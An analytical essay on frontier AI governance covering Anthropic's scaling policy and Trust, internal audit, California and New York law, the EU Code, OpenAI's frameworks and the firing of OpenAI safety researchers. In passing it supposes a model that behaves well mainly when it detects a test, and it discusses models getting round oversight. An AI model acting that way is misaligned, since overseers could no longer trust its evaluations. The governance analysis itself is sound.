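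Anthropic must investigate reports of possible breaches and document what it finds. It updates the board on these reports every quarter, and promptly tells the board about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. The company also promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone raising safety concerns.

This only works if staff know enough to notice a problem. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to show the complete Risk Report to all staff with ordinary clearance. Now it must show the complete version to at least 200 people, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said the company was growing and some material was too sensitive to share so widely. Those reasons are understandable, but fewer people can now tell whether the public version is misleading.

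After the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed some of its own breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush. Few companies would disclose a three-day delay, but the episode also shows how easily a company can respond to a broken rule by loosening it.

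### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The officer formally has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because the officer's job includes approving models. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. The officer can block a model if both must approve it, but is only an adviser if the chief executive can settle the disagreement alone.

The officer also gets involved early and sees a lot, including the complete reports, the internal criticism, major contracts and reports of breaches. An outside reviewer could hardly get involved as early or see as much.

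The arrangement is weaker on the reporting line and removal. The policy doesn't specify whom the officer reports to, set a fixed term or require board approval for a dismissal. If the officer reports to the chief executive, as seems likely for a senior employee, one of the two decision-makers controls the other's job.

In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. The current policy does not name the officer or bar them from holding another job. A chief scientist knows how the models behave and can redirect researchers quickly, whereas researchers might ignore a compliance officer with no standing among them. But a chief scientist who serves as the officer is judging research that he helps lead and has reasons to want to continue.

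The officer's duties conflict even without a second job. The same person proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees its implementation and receives complaints that it isn't working. It helps that staff can take a complaint to someone else, but they can't get a second opinion on what a rule means unless the board or the chief executive steps in.

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

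Anthropic made a firmer promise in its earlier policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). It would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. If a model became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, the company was supposed to stop. The safeguards came in numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined.

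Version 3 divides safeguards into a list Anthropic plans to follow whatever its competitors do and a list it thinks the whole industry should follow. The industry list is much more demanding. Anthropic thinks that once AI can greatly accelerate AI research, every developer should be able to argue convincingly that any malicious insider with full access, even the chief executive, would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. For itself, it promises to log all critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry list unilaterally.

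Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post published with the new version. One problem was that its thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

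Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results were weak evidence for action, and governments were moving slowly anyway. Some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need at higher levels were also more than any single company could put in place. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

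Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds the argument that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't arisen yet.

One objection is that a promise to pause only matters when pausing is hard. Anthropic kept its promise while it could manage the required safeguards, and replaced it before reaching the levels where it expected to have trouble meeting them. It was at least open about this, and a promise that a company expects to break doesn't protect anyone. But Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause and asked the Trust to approve any exception, rather than making it the default to continue.

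Every company can make the same argument about its competitors. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each decide that stopping alone would be pointless, all three will continue, and each can cite the other two as its reason. To limit this problem, Anthropic has made some commitments that depend on what its competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
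| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which it could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out the most worrying situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic hasn't promised to delay in that situation, though the board and the Trust would have to approve a Risk Report whose argument relied heavily on the careless rival. Anthropic also expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in. It remains free to pause anyway. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented Anthropic's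 steps to slow down as voluntary. These include a training delay and a 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research.

The roadmap of safety goals now has to supply some of the pressure that used to come from the threat of a pause. There is some evidence that it gets results. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such flaws. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with several months of bounties and met the goal in October.

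Other goals, such as launching ambitious security research projects, were much easier than securing a model. Anthropic had launched the projects by April, when it replaced that goal with more detailed ones. The company also chooses the goals and grades itself on them, so a good record could mean either fast progress or modest goals.

### Testing the policy on the August report

In 2026 it was hard to decide under the policy whether AI had started to speed up AI research dramatically. Anthropic considers its threshold for this met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it sees or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

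Doubling the speed of progress here means making two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in a normal year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year at double speed. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

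In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the acceleration as less than a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version, where it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

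METR, the independent evaluator, read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, that would mean growth of about 76 times instead of 81. "Less than two" was accurate, but readers could easily have assumed a much lower factor, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

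If Anthropic's assessment was wrong, the error was probably small. People with no stake in the company reviewed the private report and a lot of other internal data, and most of them reached the same conclusion. The quantity is hard to measure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's later estimate for October, which was also about two, but with a range from 1.3 to 3.

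Better measurement wouldn't have fixed the wording, though. Anthropic's staff knew how uncertain they were, but the public version conveyed less of that uncertainty than the internal one. The policy didn't require anyone independent to compare the two versions before publication. METR compared them and published its criticism on November 5, about three months after the public version came out.

A worse structural fault is that outside review becomes compulsory only once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed this threshold. If the company wrongly concludes that it hasn't, nobody outside has to check unless the Trust asks for a review. METR's review shows how useful such a check is in a borderline case, but the rule doesn't guarantee one. Anthropic could fix this by requiring outside review whenever it can't confidently rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

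Anthropic also changed the definition. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic reworded it in April and again on July 8, a week before the date that METR's judgement concerns. The July version excludes the case in which AI tools speed up research a lot but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which level progress would not be. The reason is sensible, and nothing public suggests that the company wanted to avoid an awkward finding. Still, the chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy and also decide whether Anthropic has met it. The board must approve each change but only has to consult the Trust.

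### Meeting the threshold in November

Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold in a document for investors called an S-1, the registration statement in which an American company describes its business and risks before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of the filing. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold.

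Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

Acting on a forecast is sensible because benchmarks show how fast research was going some time ago, so a company that waits for them to prove an acceleration will be late. But outsiders can't check this forecast. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models, saying it could accelerate other developers. This may well be true, and it means the public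 will see less of the more dangerous evidence.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Employees, customers and governments had to learn from an amended paragraph in a share prospectus about one of the most important findings the policy can produce. The policy didn't require a faster or more prominent notice. Anthropic said that further reports would follow.

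It is also unclear what the finding requires. Under the 2025 policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration came with required safeguards, and Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate protection. Under version 3.4, the threshold comes with plans for security research, logging of development work, tests of Claude's alignment, better attacks on the company's own filters, and Risk Reports with outside review. Anthropic had already started some of this work. But the separate rule that makes outside review compulsory refers to a highly capable model, and Anthropic hasn't designated one. In the November filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

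Anthropic's assessors changed their conclusion within months, before any released model had clearly crossed the threshold, so the November finding doesn't show that they failed. But little happens automatically when they reach such a conclusion, so a company with the same policy and less conscientious leaders could make the same finding and carry on much as before.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust after the share offering

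Anthropic's board can overrule its chief executive, so it matters who chooses the board. Like OpenAI Group, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argued that this legal form wasn't enough, because it permits directors to consider the public without making them answer to it. So in 2023 the company created a trust to choose some of its directors. Under the original design, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust would choose one of five directors at first and eventually a majority. The trustees would also get advance notice of certain important board decisions.

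The Trust kept its power to choose most of Anthropic's directors when the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust can generally elect and remove these directors through a special class of stock, but it has no vote on other shareholder business. The seven co-founders, including Amodei, control a single share with 50.1% of the general vote. Neither the Trust's stock nor the founders' share carries any claim on profits.

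*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that the Trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders can vote for the other three, but the founders have enough votes to decide those seats by themselves. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, hold shares without a general vote. An investor who wanted faster releases would therefore struggle to replace the board.

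The trustees appoint their own successors after notifying a board committee. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. One of the five places was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. The trustees are more separate from the company than the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, most of whom also sit on the board of the business they oversee.

But the Trust has less power over a particular model than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release. If the trustees thought a launch was reckless, they could ask for an outside review and press the directors to intervene. If that failed, they could replace the four directors they elect, and the new board could overrule the chief executive, but by then the model would probably be on sale. The Trust is better placed to restrain a chief executive who keeps taking bad risks than to stop one bad launch,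 except in the rare case when it must approve the Risk Report.

A vacancy can also leave the Trust without a majority. In October 2026, before the offering, one of its four seats on the board was empty, which left three directors in the Trust's seats and three in the others. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the chief executive could break a tie. If the board had split evenly over one of Amodei's own safety decisions, he would have had the deciding vote.

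Critics have long doubted that the Trust could survive a serious conflict. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from AI Lab Watch, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, on terms that Anthropic hadn't published. The October post said that the company's charter at the time contained no such mechanism, and that it was presumably in the still-private trust agreement.

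Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. The trustees' stated expertise includes AI safety, along with national security, public policy and social enterprise. But when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, the Trust's chair praised his background in law, governance and international affairs, according to Anthropic. A lawyer can judge whether a chief executive is being evasive, but will need help judging whether a test of a model's hidden abilities was any good.

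If Mowshowitz is right about the votes, the employees could decide a fight between the founders and the Trust. Many of them presumably own shares and admire the founders. They also include the people who have read the complete Risk Reports and would know whether the trustees had a valid concern.

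## Dividing risk duties: the three lines model and the law

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer helps decide whether to release a model, oversees the policy behind that decision and receives complaints about it. A bank would usually split this work between three groups. According to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), the three lines model is the standard way to do this, and most listed companies use it.

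The first line is the people who make and sell the product, and they are responsible for its risks. The second is a risk function, whose specialists help the first line and challenge its decisions. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board on whether the other two did their work.

### One release under the model

Suppose a company wants to release a model that is good enough at chemistry to worry its staff. The head of the model team owns the risk and can't hand it to a safety department. Her team has to run the tests, build a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and answer for the result if somebody gets hurt.

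A chief risk officer runs the risk function. His staff know more about chemical weapons than the developers do, so they help design the tests, but they also question the results. The developers report that the filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests. A risk specialist asks who wrote the requests and learns that the developers did, all in English. In five other languages, the filter blocks only 80%. The developers improve it, the risk officer is satisfied, and the chief executive approves the launch.

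The auditors took no part in any of this. They check the records to see whether the developers answered every objection, whether anyone moved the pass mark after seeing a score, and whether the company released the same model it had tested. They find that it didn't, because the developers retrained the model two days before launch and nobody repeated the filter tests. The auditors report this to the board's audit committee without needing the chief executive's permission. The developers had little reason to report it, and the risk officer would have been reporting a failure in his own oversight.

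### Why auditors don't approve the launch

The internal audit team can find such a fault but can't stop a launch. If the auditors also approved releases, they would be judging their own decisions, so the board would have nobody left to ask whether the approvals were any good. The developers might also take less care if an auditor's signature meant that the risk was somebody else's. Schuett therefore describes internal audit as a team that evaluates how a company manages risk and stays out of its core operations.

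However, an audit often comes too late for the model in question. The directors can act on an urgent finding, and at OpenAI the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could halt the release. More often, the audit leads to a better procedure for the next model, which is still valuable when that model is only weeks away.

AI companies fit the three lines model loosely. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) does much of the work of a risk function, but leadership can appoint developers to it. Anthropic's closest equivalent to an audit is the roughly yearly outside review of its procedures.

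Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has outside auditors regularly check the security controls that protect High models, but the framework provides for no similar check on how the SAG and the executives reach their decisions. One likely reason is that security auditors can work from established standards, while there are no agreed standards for judging whether a model is safe to release.

### The case for internal audit and its limits

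Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argues that internal audit could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He uses "internal audit" to mean a permanent team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, though people often use the term for any check by a company's own staff.

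His point about the board is the most persuasive, because directors otherwise hear about safety mainly from the executives they are supposed to oversee. OpenAI's directors learned only by chance about the unapproved GPT-4 tests in India. An auditor might have found those tests in an afternoon by comparing a list of recent tests with a list of approvals, without knowing how GPT-4 worked.

Many failures are this simple, such as a late test or a missing approval. Auditors would find it much harder to judge ambiguous evidence, for example whether Astra's successful attacks on hardened systems in long trials should outweigh its failures elsewhere. Schuett acknowledges that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise an ineffective practice. Few people can tell a good test of biological danger from a poor one, and AI companies want to hire most of them to build or test models.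 An auditor without that knowledge can confirm that a report exists and that the right people signed it.

Schuett also warns that senior management can capture the auditors. A head of audit who reports to the board may still need the chief executive's goodwill to get staff and computing power, or may hope to run a larger department. Auditors also depend on managers for access to information. An uncooperative manager can delay handing over files, and auditors can't review conversations that nobody wrote down.

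Another drawback is that developers have to keep records and answer questions when they could be working on the model. Most of them will resent this at some point, and some of the questions will be pointless.

The most serious risk is false assurance. For example, auditors might confirm that staff correctly ran all 12 tests in a company's policy and report "no significant findings" to the directors. If none of the tests covers the model's main danger, the report will reassure the directors even though the model is no safer. Auditors can reduce this risk by also reporting whether the tests were adequate, but that again takes expertise.

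Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. The findings are encouraging, but auditors have centuries of experience with fraud and almost none with AI models. The association may also arise because well-run companies are more likely to hire good auditors. Schuett claims only that internal audit is an "obvious first step" that might not be sufficient, which seems right. A small audit team would cost little compared with a training run, but it could do harm if directors treated its reports as proof that a model is safe.

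### What experts thought in 2023

In the spring of 2023, before any AI company had published a safety framework, GovAI asked experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*). It invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. They rated 50 proposed practices on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

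Respondents supported nearly all of the practices. On average, 85.2% agreed with each practice and 4.6% disagreed, and the mean score was 1.39. About 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before release and commission outside audits of their models.

The list included an internal audit team of the kind Schuett recommends. Most of the experts supported it, as they did every practice except notifying other AI companies, and no more than 13.2% opposed it. A quarter answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, more than for any other practice. Enterprise risk management means handling all of a company's risks through one coordinated system, and the experts may have been unfamiliar with the idea because it comes from corporate management rather than AI research.

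Respondents from AI companies supported the practices more strongly than academics did, with a mean score of 1.54 against 1.16, which is a little surprising because the companies would have to carry them out. But respondents only had to say what companies should do. They didn't have to choose between practices or accept a delay in return for one, so it was easy to agree with all 50. Schuett and colleagues also picked people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so the sample probably leaned towards those who already thought the risks deserved attention. The survey is a useful record of what this group believed in 2023, but it isn't evidence of whether the practices work.

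### California and New York

California's SB 53 turned some of these voluntary practices into legal duties. Its main rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, according to the full text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

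The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects. One is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", and the law adds almost no detail about those practices. Another is how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house. Somebody therefore has to review them, but the reviewer could be the developer who built the model. The law doesn't require a risk function, an internal audit team or a board committee.

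SB 53 leaves companies almost entirely free to choose their structure. OpenAI's advisory group, Anthropic's officer and Google's councils could all satisfy it. Even xAI, where Elon Musk said safety was everyone's job, could probably have written that down as its governance practice, as long as it also explained how it put the idea into effect.

The law is stricter about whether large developers follow their own frameworks. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, though only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The same maximum applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The law also requires an anonymous channel for staff reports, and the company must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

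These rules give a company a good reason to set up internal audit anyway, because somebody needs to check that it follows its framework before its lawyers publish a statement saying so. Its executives would presumably want an auditor to find a broken promise before the attorney general does, even though a million dollars is a small sum for a frontier AI company.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hochul had complained that the earlier version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute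 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers then replaced much of the text with text from California's law but kept several important provisions of their own.

New York, though, adds little on internal governance for now. It and California require identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

New York may still end up stricter. Its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, gets a new AI office that can write further rules. Large developers will have to file disclosure statements and pay the office's costs, and the penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation, according to BillTrack50. As a financial regulator, the department knows the three lines model well and might one day ask AI companies for something like it.

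### The European Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) covers how a company should organise itself in much more detail. The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't follow the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

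The safety and security chapter borrows heavily from the three lines model. It asks companies to allocate four jobs, and describes an allocation that regulators will presume to be adequate:

- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives in charge of research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. This person must not also be responsible for research or products.
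- A head of internal audit, or someone similar, gives the overseers assurance that the arrangements work.

The chapter also requires the company's leadership to make sure that the people with these jobs get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a rule might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

The measure on risk culture is vaguer. Companies should encourage staff to take a balanced approach to risk, and the chapter lists signs of success. For example, leaders explain the company's framework to staff, people can challenge decisions, and those who assess risks have enough independence and the right incentives to be honest about them. A company can also survey its staff anonymously about whether they feel able to raise concerns. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken this measure,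 but a regulator could at least ask to see the survey.

The Code lets companies choose their own structure, but a company that departs from the suggested allocation has more to explain. OpenAI's merger of safety and research fits that allocation awkwardly. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, presumably couldn't be the separate executive who monitors risk if she is also responsible for research. OpenAI may have given that job to someone else, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it complies with the Code, doesn't name anyone.

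For EU purposes, OpenAI's framework assigns oversight to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that legally provides its models in Europe. The SSC also sees important changes to the framework. A subsidiary's directors are in a weak position to challenge the parent company, which can normally replace them, so OpenAI may have satisfied the Code without adding much independent oversight.

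### OpenAI's two frameworks

California can penalise a company for breaking the safety framework that SB 53 requires, so every extra promise in that framework adds legal risk. In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as its SB 53 framework. It kept the Preparedness Framework as a separate document for its own use.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
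|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Meeting baseline legal requirements in California and the EU |
| Scale of harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
| Dangers | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
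| A model reaches the top level of ability | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No automatic halt; OpenAI doesn't release the model while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will use outside testers if it thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available | OpenAI "may" ask for outside input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Approves threat models and judges abilities and safeguards | Makes recommendations and can propose changes to the framework |
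| Internal use | Covers major internal agents, and Critical models during development | Covers some internal use, where a model might get round oversight |

Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version" of the old one. The campaign argues that by omitting its stronger promises, OpenAI casts serious doubt on its commitment to them. It also mentions claims that OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. A company facing such claims has an obvious reason to promise less in the document the state can enforce.

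OpenAI (2026) attributes the difference to the documents' purposes. It wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the new framework applies the relevant parts to "specific regulatory obligations". On this account, the shorter list of promises reflects what the law requires, and OpenAI hasn't withdrawn anything.

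OpenAI's later behaviour gives this explanation some support. Three months after publishing the new framework, it paused some of its training because Astra might have reached the Critical level. Only the older Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level. Not For Private Gain itself cites the pause as a sign that the older framework was still in effect.

The critics also overstate some of the differences. The older promise to use outside testers already applied only when OpenAI decided that a release needed them. The new framework covers much smaller disasters than the old one and some dangers it left out, though OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory. SB 53 also requires OpenAI to publish any material change to the new framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

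But the critics are right about the most important difference, which is that the framework California can enforce doesn't include the automatic halt. If OpenAI carried on developing a Critical model without adequate safeguards, it would break the Preparedness Framework but not necessarily the enforceable one. The state might still have a case if OpenAI had told the public that it was following the halt rule, since the ban on misleading statements covers statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. That would be harder to prove than a plain breach, and OpenAI could avoid the problem by changing the rule first.

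The new framework's coverage of internal use looks narrow even by the law's standard. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. OpenAI's scope statement mentions only that one risk. It doesn't clearly cover others, such as an employee using an unreleased model to plan an attack.

OpenAI's lawyers acted roughly as one would expect under a law that enforces companies' promises but lets them decide what to promise. It would be better for California to require a few specific commitments from every company than to make every published safety policy legally binding, which would give companies a reason to publish less. The first commitments would be to halt development when a model is too dangerous for its safeguards, and to have an auditor who can tell the board if the company doesn't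 halt.

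## Staff who object and outside evaluators inside the company

An auditor can tell the board about a broken rule only if it appears in the records or somebody mentions it. Often a single engineer is the first to suspect a problem with a model, and the engineer usually tells a manager. A manager who has promised to deliver the model by Friday may not pass the concern on.

A manager can keep bad news from going further under either design. In separate review, the developers supply much of what the reviewers read, so if a manager leaves out an awkward result, the reviewers may approve in good faith without having seen it. In an integrated design, the manager who hears the bad news may also decide what to do about it. Both designs need a way for staff to raise concerns without going through that manager, and staff who dare to use it.

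### Ways around the manager

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI notices that a new model behaves well mainly when it detects signs of a test. Her manager thinks the evidence is too weak to include in the report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

Going to the manager first was still reasonable. OpenAI (2026) encourages this in its Raising Concerns Policy, because safety questions often need a lot of context, and a manager can order another test the same afternoon. The policy bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, but it doesn't count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation, and the manager writes her performance review.

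An employee who objects could go to a senior safety official, who is better able than most to judge her evidence. At Anthropic this could be the Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps approve models. At OpenAI it could be the head of safety or a member of the SAG, which can ask for a deeper study but can't stop the launch. The ban on retaliation still applies, but the official will know who complained and may have approved the tests she is criticising.

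If she would rather not give her name, she can use the Integrity Line, an anonymous channel that OpenAI opened in April 2024. The compliance team runs it and can write back to her without learning who she is. What happens next depends on how the team classifies her report:

- Misconduct leads to an investigation. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks the investigators for conflicts of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days.
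- A safety concern leads to a review with experts, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. The compliance team checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information. It can pass the matter to senior leadership, the SAG or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

The safety review suits this researcher quite well, because she is complaining that the SAG hasn't heard something. It would help less if she thought the SAG had heard everything and got it wrong. The policy also doesn't mention checking the experts for conflicts of interest, and the people who know most about a new model may work for her manager. Anonymity won't protect her much if only four people ran the test.

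The SSC has more power than anyone else a staff member could take an objection to, since it can require safeguards or halt a release. She can write to it directly, but its part-time members would need help judging her evidence, and they might turn to the managers she was trying to bypass.

Outside the company, she can report to a government agency without telling OpenAI first. The policy lists the California Attorney General's hotline as one option. The attorney general can sue over a breach of SB 53, but a lawsuit would probably end long after the launch.

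An outside evaluator could repeat her test and perhaps publish the result. But the policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct, so she would need to be sure that OpenAI allowed her to talk to the evaluator.

AIWI, which advises people inside AI companies on reporting concerns, warns that raising a concern internally may increase personal risk. It cites research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure shows that people who report internally can still face retaliation, but it doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator, because most people probably complain internally first.

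### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around October 1, 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang was a programme manager who, according to the three, co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

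OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with a number of violations. On October 9 it added that "a thorough investigation" had preceded the dismissals, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. It also denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or which rule each of them broke.

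The more detailed accounts come from the researchers themselves. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the reasons they say it gave them.

| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
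| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He was working on an agreement between companies, with the knowledge of directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

The three also denied leaking material for a September article in The Information about whether people could still monitor OpenAI's Astra model. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the leak had damaged their own efforts to persuade companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't follow. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

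Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) make a similar argument based on the timing. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The piece argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so.

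This explanation fits what Korbak and Balesni say they heard, but it doesn't fit Wang's account, which concerns an executive's email. OpenAI's explanation could cover all three cases but is too vague for outsiders to check. An employer can have good reason to dismiss someone who gives secrets to outsiders, and may be unable to describe those secrets in public. But that doesn't explain why, as Korbak says, OpenAI gave him the reason only verbally.

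The researchers published their letter on October 8 and addressed it to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent evaluators into the company, and to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor for as long as its safety depends on monitoring. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, but did not ask for their jobs back.

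The employees OpenAI dismissed warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their impression, and they have a stake in it, but the danger is real even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because an employee who doesn't know which conversation with METR was improper will probably avoid most of them.

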